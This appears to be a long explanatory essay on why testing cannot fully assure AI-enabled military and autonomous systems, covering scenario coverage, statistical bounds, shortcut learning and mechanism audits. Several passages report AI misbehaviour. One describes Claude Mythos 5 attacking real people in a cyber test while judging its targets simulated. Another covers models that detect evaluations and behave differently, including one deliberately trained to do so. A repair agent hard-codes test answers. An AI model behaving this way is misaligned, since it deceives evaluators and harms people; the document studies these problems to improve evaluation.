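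The paper also offers a more efficient way to look for rare failures than running more prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If they try and fail, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold. Getting the same drop from passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of one in a thousand. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of attempts, because the attackers learn from each attempt before making the next. The method also requires knowing both percentages. To measure the first, testers need to try the team against a model they know to be unsafe. Laboratories often have such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report how often their attackers succeed.

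## Why tested scenarios say little about untested ones

The number of passes measures how the system performed in the mix of conditions that testers ran. To claim anything about other conditions, testers have to extrapolate. How far they can extrapolate depends on coverage, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines as the range of input conditions under which people understand the system.

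Because coverage is defined in terms of understanding, it depends only partly on the number of tests. Repeating one scenario doesn't widen coverage, but a few missile shots backed by a validated model can cover a great deal. Coverage in this sense also differs from structural code coverage, since a test series can run every line of a program without testing most weather conditions.

### How many scenarios there are

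The Department of Defense lists what can vary around an autonomous system. Weather alone contributes ten factors, from humidity to the angle of the sun. Terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces each add more. The Department estimates that conditions and scenarios could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

The multiplication gets there quickly. The table below imagines a drone that searches for military vehicles, and gives each factor only a few settings.

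| Group | Factors and number of settings | Combinations in the group | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | light 4, rain or snow 3, visibility 3, wind 3 | 108 | 108 |
| Terrain | surface 6, vegetation 3, buildings 3 | 54 | 5,832 |
| Background | civilian vehicles 3, people 3, animals 2 | 18 | 104,976 |
| Target | type 8, concealment 4, distance 5, viewing angle 8 | 1,280 | 134,369,280 |
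| Enemy action | decoys 2, jamming 3, smoke 2 | 12 | 1,612,431,360 |
| Friendly forces | number nearby 3, state of data link 3 | 9 | 14,511,882,240 |

Nineteen coarse factors give 14.5 billion combinations. A team that ran one test a minute, day and night, would need about 27,600 years to test them all. Two more factors with ten settings each would raise the total to 1.45 trillion. The guided-weapon experiment that the Pentagon's operational testers use as their example had four factors and 32 combinations.

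A missile can also meet its target at billions of combinations of speed, height, angle and temperature, so the number of possible scenarios alone does not explain why AI systems are hard to test. With older weapons, testers could use physics to predict how such factors would affect the machine, and a human operator dealt with most of the surroundings, such as a civilian lorry beside the target.

### Filling in between the tests

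Suppose a missile hits its target at 5 kilometres and again at 15. Engineers can use the equations of flight to predict the result at 10 kilometres and say how far off the prediction might be. Suppose a neural network recognises a tank at 500 metres and at 1,500. It will probably recognise the tank at 1,000 metres too, but no known equation relates its scores at different distances. Testers are therefore guessing from experience with similar pictures, and they can't put a limit on the error.

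The Department concludes that testers must characterise learned components through comprehensive testing of the whole system, because there may be no physics model that predicts the components' outputs. Seven months earlier, the same office had published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input and have so many parameters. The later guidebook therefore prescribes testing that, for many AI components, the earlier one describes as infeasible.

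Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much testers miss when they infer the results of untested cases from tested ones. They gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They damaged the pictures in five ways, such as blur and poor contrast, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That makes 40 single changes and 400 combinations of a picture change with a wording change for every question. The researchers ran them all and collected 2.6 million answers, so they could check what they would have missed by running only some of the tests.

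The two Qwen models failed at least one test that combined two changes on 26 to 29 percent of the questions where they had passed all 40 single-change tests. These failures were sparse, making up less than 0.6 percent of the combined tests on those questions.

Wan and Wang also tried something like the aerospace engineers' inference from the edges of the flight envelope. They kept only the 25 combinations in which both kinds of damage were at full strength. Of the questions that passed all 25, between 11 and 14 percent still failed at some weaker combination. On one question about a colour, the model passed all the single changes and all the most severe combinations, but its answer changed from "black" to "brown" when slight blur was combined with a few misread letters. It failed four of the 400 combinations.

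The comparison with a flight envelope is imperfect because the program that damaged the questions made new edits at each strength, so a mild typing error could fall on a different word from a severe one. Chance and bad grading explain only some of the failures. When the researchers reran the failed cases, about 90 percent failed again, while well under 1 percent of comparable passes became failures. Another model had graded most of the answers, and when the researchers checked the most doubtful failures themselves, they confirmed 80 to 89 percent of them. These were small models doing a civilian task, so the percentages do not transfer to a target detector. But the results show that an inference engineers routinely make about aircraft can fail for a learned system, even when testers know every factor and can set each one exactly.

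### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

Gaps like these matter more when the missed conditions are more common in the field than on the test range. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong testers can be in that case if they see only inputs and outputs. The system behaves exactly like a safe one except under some condition, which has probability e in each test and a higher probability d in use. Losses run from 0 for a harmless result to 1 for a complete failure, and L is the average loss when the condition holds minus the average loss when it doesn't. The risk in use is the average loss in use.

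After m tests drawn at random, any method of estimating that risk has a worst-case expected error of at least

(dL / 4)(1 − e)ᵐ.

To prove this, Srivastava compares a safe system with one that fails under the condition. Their risks in use differ by at least dL. In testing, their outputs are identical until the condition occurs, and the chance that it never occurs in m tests is (1 − e)ᵐ. If it never occurs, the test record fits both systems equally well. If each system is equally likely, an estimate of the risk will then fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time, and it will be off by at least dL/2 when it does. The average error when the condition never occurs is therefore at least dL/4.

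A condition might occur once in 10,000 tests but half the time in use, and always cause a failure. Then e is 0.0001, d is 0.5 and L is 1. After 1,000 tests, the chance that testers have not seen the condition is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905 = 0.113. Any estimate of the failure rate will therefore be off by an average of 11 percentage points or more for at least one of the two systems. The unsafe system would fail on half its missions. Yet nine times in ten it would pass all 1,000 tests, and the zero-failure formula would give a reliability of 99.7 percent, which is correct for the mix of conditions in the tests.

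| Tests | Chance that no test meets the condition | Expected error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.046 |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.006 |

Testers would first meet the condition after 10,000 tests on average, but they would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once.

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. This may not matter much for the average driver, but someone who lives in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, so d is close to 1. The Department of Defense describes a similar military case, in which a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite is designed for a minor conflict and then needed in a major one where satellite signals are unavailable.

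Testers who suspect that snow matters can drive in snow, and then e is no longer small. The theorem covers testers who draw their scenarios at random from a fixed mix, so it is most worrying for conditions that nobody has thought of, like the mountain road with no rise at its edge. Srivastava's second bound, for testers who choose each test based on earlier results, is (eL/4)(1 − me), or only about 0.00002 in the worked case. It is so much smaller because the proof deals with conditions that are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The paper therefore does not show that testers who choose thoughtfully do as badly as those who choose at random. Srivastava also constructs the worst possible systems and acknowledges that typical trained models may not behave like them.

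No test reproduces the condition of being in real use, and some models appear to recognise tests, so they may behave differently in use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's replications of a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cyber test. In the replications, the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons this way. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The institute and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More behavioural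 tests may not settle such questions, because *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that these tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but without the model's cooperation they cannot show that it is unable to.

Srivastava also considers testers who can look inside the system with a probe, an instrument that reads the internal state and reports whether the condition holds. The probe's quality γ is the share of cases with the condition that it flags, plus the share of cases without it that it clears, minus 1. To estimate the risk in use to within a tolerance t, with a chance of at most η of missing that tolerance, it is enough to have

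m ≥ (18 / (γ²t²)) ln(12 / η)

samples. The rarity e has dropped out of the formula. With a probe that is right 95 percent of the time in both kinds of case, a tolerance of 0.1 and η at 5 percent, the answer is about 12,200.

This result requires that the hidden condition have just two states, that the testers know how accurate the probe is, and that they have 12,200 samples from actual use and another 12,200 from tests. The proof also estimates losses from the test samples as though the condition appeared in many of them, but at a rate of one in 10,000 it would appear about once. Scored samples from actual use would solve that problem, but testers who had them would hardly need the probe. By the inequality used in the proof, they could estimate the risk just as precisely by counting the failures in 185 such samples. A probe is more useful when testers can record what a system meets in the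 field but can't tell whether it responded correctly, because the probe can show them which condition to stage in a test.

### What testers do about the gaps

Department of Defense regulations require statistical methods of test design, including designed experiments, in which testers vary several factors at once according to a plan so that they can separate each factor's effect afterwards. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but a standard plan of 32 runs can estimate the average effect of every factor if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises testers to break the system into parts, such as perception and planning, and to use the results of each round of tests to choose the next.

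This is an efficient way to learn which known factors matter. It helps less with a factor that nobody listed, or with a failure that happens only when rain, low sun and a wet road combine. These experiments estimate averages, which failures as sparse as the ones Wan and Wang found barely change.

For a combinatorial suite, testers instead build a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, and lets the other factors take any setting (*TestifAI*, 2026). Covering every pair of settings in the drone table would take at least 64 tests, because the two largest factors have eight settings each. The total would probably still be under a hundred, compared with 14.5 billion tests for every full combination. Testers who rely on the smaller set are assuming that most failures need only a few factors to coincide.

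Wan and Wang tested that assumption. They used four factors, the kind and strength of picture damage and the kind and strength of wording damage, and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values from any two factors. On the Qwen models, these arrays found only 53 to 57 percent of the questions that had a hidden failure. An array can miss the failure that turned black into brown, for example, because it must include blur together with misread letters at least once, but not necessarily at the strengths that cause the failure. Guaranteeing every combination of all four factors would take the full set of 400 tests. A simpler plan that also used 25 tests, but started with the most severe damage, found 65 to 68 percent.

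Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage, for example, counts the units that a set of tests activates, much as engineers count the lines of code that their tests reach. Others divide the possible inputs into regions and count how many the tests visit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that combining such structural measures with combinatorial testing ignores how AI reaches its results statistically, and questions whether one scheme for dividing up the inputs would work for more complex recognition systems. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably help testers find defects, and they judge a test suite by the failures it exposes.

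Simulation is the only one of these methods that can approach the full number of combinations. A computing centre that completed 1,000 simulated flights a second would cover all 14.5 billion combinations in the drone table in 168 days. In automatic domain randomisation, a program creates scenarios by varying the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise within ranges that testers set, and it produces far more of them than people could write by hand. Testers can also stage crashes and attacks without endangering anyone, and run the system's actual software in the simulation.

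Simulation lets testers run more scenarios, but those scenarios must be realistic. Engineers could check the AIM-9X simulation against real flights because they knew which quantities to compare. A simulator for a camera-based detector has to produce pictures that the network processes as it would real ones, but testers don't know which details the network uses. A simulated tank may look perfect to a person but lack a texture that the network depends on. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls the general problem the reality gap and advises testers to use simulation alongside live testing, never in place of it. It adds that some decision-making software runs properly only at normal speed, in which case simulation loses much of its advantage in the number of scenarios testers can run. Given these limits, the guidebook's claim that simulation can address all operational conditions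 and edge cases is too strong.

Testers can also use the simulator to search for failures instead of sampling evenly. Boundary-search tools look for places where the output changes sharply and concentrate more runs there. If a detector's score drops sharply between 900 and 1,000 metres in haze, the tool narrows the range, and testers can fly a real sortie at that distance. In failure-path testing, testers feed the system invalid inputs or cut its network connection, and check that it recovers or shuts down safely. The Department notes that boundary search requires a sufficiently representative simulation, and that identifying all the ways a complex system might fail is difficult.

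There is good evidence that directed search finds more failures than even coverage does. Wan and Wang ranked the 400 combinations by how often they had caused failures in other models, and tested the riskiest first. On pictures not used in the ranking, this order found about 80 percent of the affected Qwen questions within 25 tests. Some experience therefore carried over between models that do the same task and are subject to the same kinds of damage, although Porter and colleagues had argued that experience with one machine learning system does not carry over to the next. But the search still missed about a fifth of the affected questions, in a set of only 400 combinations that the researchers had drawn up. It could not have found a failure caused by, say, an object partly hidden behind another, because none of the 400 involved one.

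A directed search is also not a representative sample, so the share of its runs that end in failure doesn't measure how often the system will fail in service. If the search finds nothing, testers need to know how often it finds faults that are present, as they do with Kaur's teams of attackers.

The developers' remaining option is to claim less by declaring an operating envelope, a written list of the conditions in which they support the system's use, and testing thoroughly inside it. If the drone's makers limit it to full daylight, dry weather, good visibility and one type of ground, the 14.5 billion combinations fall to 67 million. That is still far too many to fly, but the conditions inside the envelope resemble one another more closely, so testers have less to infer. They can also match the tests to the intended use, which brings e closer to d in Srivastava's bound.

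An envelope can list only conditions that somebody has thought of. Daylight is easy to specify and check, but the pattern of blur and lettering that causes a particular network to make errors has no name, and it may occur on a clear day inside the declared limits. Commanders also need a way to enforce the envelope in operation, for example by keeping drones on the ground when fog comes in.

In war, operators also use systems outside the limits their designers had in mind. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When operators needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed new techniques for using the same bomb. An autonomous ground vehicle built for American roads might similarly have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings. The bomb's operators could judge whether the new use would work,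 but the Department expects that job to fall largely to testers for an autonomous vehicle. They would have to examine the new conditions before anyone could rely on the vehicle there.

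## Why a correct output does not reveal how it was produced

Testers could extrapolate further from their scenarios if they knew what a learned system was responding to when it passed, but correct outputs are weak evidence of that. Many different rules give the same outputs on any finite set of tests, and two systems can even give the same outputs on every input while computing them differently.

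### A sign or a shade of red

The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a learned camera system that recognises stop signs, though nobody is sure how. The system might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. Engineers can't always tell whether it does by examining the algorithm.

Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 pictures, half of them with a stop sign. Ten of the other 500 contain something else in the same red, such as a parked van. A detector that responds only to the colour will get 990 pictures right, while one that recognises signs but misses one in twenty will get 975. If the testers had put red objects in half of the pictures without a sign, the colour detector would have got 750 right.

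A detector can pass the usual tests while following any of many different rules. Each picture can be described by whether it has three features: the red, the eight-sided shape and the word STOP. These features can combine in eight ways. A rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. On real roads the three features nearly always occur together, so a test set may contain little more than two combinations, all three features or none. A detector that passes both could be following any of 2⁶, or 64, rules, including "stop for red", "stop for eight sides" and "stop for the word". Adding the red van to the tests halves the number to 32 and eliminates "stop for red".

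Five more well-chosen pictures would eliminate all but one rule, but only because the example has just three features. Real pictures vary in far too many ways for testers to try every combination.

Training favours some of the surviving rules over others, and many of those it favours are good ones. If it picked among them at random, networks would do no better than chance on new pictures, and they do far better. But a test score can't show which of the surviving rules the network learned.

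### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching (*GridVQA-X*, 2026).

One of the best-documented cases involves a military dataset, MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. Its training and test images contain the same clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews later research on the dataset. A network trained on clutter alone scored over 40 percent, while guessing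 among the standard task's ten vehicle types would score about 10. In a separate experiment, removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 percent to 33, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27.

Some of the fall to 33 percent may come from unfamiliarity, since a vehicle with no ground around it is unlike any image in the training set. Replacing the clutter with different clutter avoids some of this problem, but accuracy still drops to 50–60 percent. Most earlier studies used small networks and a single training run, but the 2026 paper reproduces the effect with a modern network and three runs. A classifier could therefore score 98 percent on this benchmark and do much worse on vehicles standing on different ground.

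Current models also take shortcuts when a test allows them. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks, most of which were built to test reasoning across several images, and found that a single image was enough to answer 21.2 percent of the questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the pictures from a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, and one model, Gemma4-31B, still got every answer right.

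This doesn't mean that good scores usually come from shortcuts. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gave 14 models four-option questions about pictures and sound. With only the text, the models beat guessing by 16 percentage points on average, and with all the material they beat it by roughly 45 to 55. Shortcuts in the text therefore explained a minority of their success, which the researchers could learn only by also testing the models without the pictures and sound.

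### The same training, different rules

Biased training data are the usual explanation for shortcuts. In one medical case, doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those data, so engineers who found the fault in one network could expect it in others trained on the same data.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on the same data with the same design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The networks scored about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results differed on stress tests, which probe one specific behaviour, for example by distorting images or comparing results between groups of patients. The researchers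 found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks with equally good scores and nothing in the procedure determines which one it produces. Testers who establish that one network recognises the sign and not the colour therefore cannot assume the same of a second network from the same procedure, even if the data and the score are identical.

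Networks can also reach the same answers from different evidence. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) deliberately looked for this in METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, and produced three high-performing models whose most important genes did not overlap with those of ten baseline models. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that such importance rankings are estimates. Disagreement between two rankings is evidence that the models use different features, but it doesn't prove that they have different mechanisms.

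### Two networks, one set of outputs

A detector that responds to red and one that responds to signs will disagree about a red van, so a test that includes a red van can tell them apart. But some mechanisms can't be told apart by their outputs. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time while another calculates n(n + 1)/2, and both will give the same answer for every n.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks that match in this way and are simple enough to analyse exactly. Each has four units that are either on or off. The first network is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. At every step, each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. Because the units make random errors, the four follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 percent of the time. The input is the starting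 state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later.

The second network is a chain in which signals travel only forwards. Each unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7 percent of the time. The input is again the starting state of unit 1, but the output is the state of unit 3 two steps later.

To see why they match, write "on" as −1 and "off" as +1. The odd-number rule then becomes multiplication, because each unit's new value is the product of the other three. After two steps, the starting value of unit 1 has entered the calculation three times and the starting value of every other unit twice. Any value multiplied by itself gives 1, so only the starting value of unit 1 remains, apart from errors. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, and fidelities multiply. For the recurrent network this gives

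0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155.

The chain has two links, each with a fidelity of 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155. In both networks, the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8 percent, whatever state the other units started in.

He and colleagues measure the internal difference using integrated information, φ, which is roughly how much of a network's influence on its own past and future states is lost when the network is cut into parts in the least damaging way. Its value is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network. It is zero for the chain, because nothing feeds into the first unit and a cut there removes no influence. A contested theory identifies φ with consciousness, but the argument about testing requires only that φ is a precisely defined property that the outputs do not determine.

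The networks' outputs match only when testers read them after two steps, and differ after one step or three. He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network and any delay chosen in advance, there is a forward-only network that gives the same output at that delay. A tester can distinguish a particular forward-only network from the recurrent one by choosing a new delay, but another forward-only network will match the recurrent one at that delay.

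Testers can tell the two networks apart quickly by recording their interior units. If they record only one unit, with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time, they need about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. If they record all four units, they need about four trials.

### The same accuracy from different parts

He and colleagues built that pair by hand, but ordinary training also produces networks that perform alike and work differently. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find out which units stored the answer so far, the researchers let each network read the beginnings of two different strings, copied the values of some hidden units from one reading into the other, and then let it finish. They counted a set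 of units as sufficient if the final answer followed the copied values more than 90 percent of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They did the same with Pythia-160m, a language model that its developers trained ten times, changing only the random seed. Each version has 144 attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. One task gives the model a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. The model has to complete it with "Mary". All ten versions get this right 91 to 99 percent of the time. In two versions, a single head is enough to carry the answer. Four versions need two heads, three need three, and in the last one the smallest set that the researchers found has five.

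The mechanism can also change while the score stays about the same. In the training run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on this task stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of sentences in which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. A tester who checked only accuracy would have concluded that further training had changed little.

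It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Using two heads instead of three may not change any output, and He and colleagues do not show that the versions with more heads fail on different sentences. They do show that accuracy on the task gives almost no information about which components the model uses to perform it.

### What it costs to establish a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues also calculate how much evidence a claim about mechanism requires. Take the claim that a network's φ is above 0.1 bits. Some possible mechanisms would make it false, and the hardest one to rule out is the one whose results look most like those of the real network. The information distance, D*, measures how far away that closest rival is:

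D* = max over w of the smallest value, over all rivals, of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ Pₐ′).

Each experiment testers can run is labelled a, and wₐ is the share of trials they give it. Pₐ is the distribution of results from the real mechanism, and Pₐ′ is the distribution a rival would produce. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one result favours the real mechanism over the rival, on a logarithmic scale. The maximum corresponds to the most informative way of dividing the trials among the experiments.

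If testers accept a risk α of asserting a false claim, and want a procedure that is sure to assert the true one eventually, they need on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. For the matched pair, D* is zero when testers can only set the input and read the output after two steps. The chain is a rival, because its φ is zero and the claim is false of it, and it produces exactly the same results as the recurrent network. Every KL term is therefore zero. A procedure with no more than a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the chain has no more than a 5 percent chance of passing the recurrent network. More trials do not help, whereas in Srivastava's bound for randomly drawn scenarios they eventually reveal the rare condition.

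When testers can intervene inside a network, D* is often above zero, and they can calculate how many tests they need. If they claim that copying a particular pair of heads changes a model's answer more than 90 percent of the time, the closest alternative is a model in which copying them changes the answer exactly 90 percent of the time. With α at 5 percent, the formula gives these minimum numbers of tests.

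| True success rate | D* | Interventions needed on average, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | about 21,000 |

Halving a small gap between the true rate and the threshold makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to audit it. Most claims had the form "at most k heads are enough to carry this answer". The team certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of the certified claims, so testers could estimate beforehand how many such an audit would need.

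A common alternative is to try each candidate set of heads on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. Each additional candidate gives a false claim another chance to pass by luck, as repeating a test series does. In six models of the GPT-2 family, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The slower certificates accepted no such false claim in 3,600 audits.

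Before the audit, the researchers ran a search and a pilot study, then registered claims that the pilot suggested were true. They audited only those they had the resources to test, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that inspectors can answer nearly any question about a model. The search and the pilot took eight million interventions, and the certificates took about 340,000. The tasks were very simple, such as naming a country's capital. Inspectors can know that three heads carry the answer without knowing what rule the heads follow, or whether they would carry it in a quite different kind of sentence.

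How hard a claim is to check also depends on its form. Inspectors need only one example to show that some small set of heads is enough, but to show that no smaller set would do, they have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Many of the assurances a weapons buyer would want are of this harder kind, such as that no part of the system responds to the colour red on its own.

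### What varying the inputs can recover

Testers without access to the inside can still learn which inputs a system uses if they change those inputs in the right combinations. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, work out which combinations are enough for one class of system. The system takes n positive quantities v₁ to vₙ and reports

output = κ · v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · … · vₙ^θₙ.

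Each exponent θ shows how strongly the output depends on that input, and an exponent of zero means that the system ignores it. If testers multiply the inputs by factors a₁ to aₙ, the output changes by a ratio r, where

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + … + θₙ log aₙ.

Each change to the inputs therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown exponents. Testers can solve for all n exponents only if they have n independent equations, that is, only if the matrix of log-factors has rank n.

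A stop-sign detector might calculate its score by raising the strength of the red and the clarity of the eight-sided shape to separate exponents, then multiplying the results. One detector uses only colour, with exponents (1, 0), another uses only shape, with (0, 1), and a third relies equally on both, with (0.5, 0.5). If testers double both inputs together, all three scores double. If they quadruple both inputs, all three scores quadruple, so a larger change of the same kind doesn't distinguish the detectors either. If testers double only the red, the colour detector's score doubles, the shape detector's stays the same and the mixed detector's rises by 41 percent.

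| Change to the inputs | Colour-user | Shape-user | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ×2, shape ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Red ×4, shape ×4 | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Red ×2, shape unchanged | ×2 | ×1 | ×1.41 |

Correct answers on ten thousand pictures of stop signs in different weather may not reveal whether a system relies on colour or shape, if weather fades the two together. Testing it on a few pictures of red vans and unpainted signs would, because these show one feature without the other.

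The theorem applies only if testers can list the inputs and the exponents are the same everywhere. Real models can break the second condition. Khanbayov and colleagues showed three vision-language models videos of droplets falling past a ruler and asked how fast the droplets were moving. In some trials, they halved or doubled the ruler's scale, which should have changed the reported speed by the same factor. They ran the full set of three independent changes on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its response to the halved scale implied an exponent of +0.33 and its response to the doubled scale implied −0.31, so no single exponent could describe the model.

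Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated the best score a model could get without using the ruler. The ruler showed its true scale, half of it or double it equally often, so a model that always reported the same scale could be right at most a third of the time. When the three models were supposed to read the scale from the ruler, they got it right once in 726 attempts, because they nearly always gave a round value such as 1 millimetre per mark, and the true spacing was 1.5875 millimetres. The same models scored higher, 33.3 percent, when they were told to ignore the video and report the true spacing every time.

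Testers can use this kind of baseline even where the theorem doesn't apply. Before they accept a detector, they can calculate what a colour-only rule would score on their pictures. If that rule would score 99 percent, a detector's score of 99 percent does not show that it recognises signs.

### If two systems behave alike, does the mechanism matter?

Someone deciding whether to field a weapon may object that the mechanism doesn't matter. If two detectors give the same output on every input, they will stop at the same signs and ignore the same vans, so the difference in how they work would interest only researchers.

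If a system is known to give the correct output for every possible input, how it produces those outputs largely doesn't matter. A controller with ten on-off inputs and no memory has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so testers can try them all. If each combination always gives the same output and every output is correct, testers can predict what the controller will do without knowing how it works. A mathematical proof that covers every permitted input would serve the same purpose. Many differences in mechanism are also harmless. For example, it may well not matter whether a model uses two attention heads or three.

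Testers of a camera-based detector see its outputs only on the inputs they try. They care about the mechanism because it determines the outputs on all other inputs. For example, a detector that relies on colour and one that relies on shape may give the same outputs in every test but different outputs when a red van is parked by the road.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the point formally for AI models that may detect a test. The theorem assumes that evaluators see the model's behaviour in a finite set of situations, that the model can adjust its behaviour to cues associated with testing, and that two possible models act identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those situations can reveal which of the two models the evaluators have.

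The conclusion is close to a restatement of the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro says the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result. Its practical importance depends largely on how often training produces such a model. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen by accident.

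A second result in the paper is more useful to testers, because it limits how differently a model can behave. Let I be the amount of information, in natural units, that the available cues give about whether the model is being tested, with testing and real use equally likely. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

V = √(2I).

If the cues would let a model guess correctly 55 percent of the time whether it is being tested, I is about 0.005 and V is about 0.10, so an action that the model takes in 2 percent of tests could occur in at most 12 percent of real uses. Making tests resemble operations therefore has a measurable benefit. The limit is less reassuring about rare events, because a signal that an enemy sends once in 10,000 missions adds almost nothing to I, yet a model could fail every time the signal appeared.

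Mechanism also matters when part of a system breaks, because two systems that are indistinguishable when intact can behave very differently after damage. In the matched pair from He and colleagues, suppose that the fourth unit of each network starts to produce random values. The chain takes its output from the third unit, so its output does not change. In the recurrent network, the fidelity of the fourth unit drops to zero, the whole product becomes zero, and the output no longer depends on the input. Testers could detect this difference by testing damaged systems too, but they would need some knowledge of the mechanism to decide which parts to break.

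### The case for behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, agree that scores do not show how a system works, but argue instead that researchers should test behaviour more thoroughly, as scientists do with animals and people. In one of their examples, two agents have to repair a faulty program, and both score full marks because their programs pass a set of tests. The first agent writes in the expected answers for the failing cases, while the second finds the underlying fault.

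They define the problem by what a measurement can identify. Let M be the score and φ a property that testers care about, such as robustness (φ here is not the integrated information that He and colleagues measure). If two agents can have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a second measurement of the agent's actions, B, which must differ whenever φ differs. For the program repair, B might be the size and structure of the edits.

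A pass-or-fail result reveals little about how a system produced its output, but testers can observe much more without opening the system. They can change one feature at a time, remove the pictures, swap the background or cut off a sensor. Cherep and colleagues describe a study in which a simple controller for walking robots competed well with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks, although it didn't use its sensors. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. The researchers could therefore tell which controllers depended on their sensors without looking inside any of them.

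Testers also learn more per trial from deliberate changes of this kind than from repeating ordinary scenarios. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two explanations that both fit the existing data. For example, testers who suspect that a detector is using colour would learn more from one good picture of a red van than from another thousand pictures of signs.

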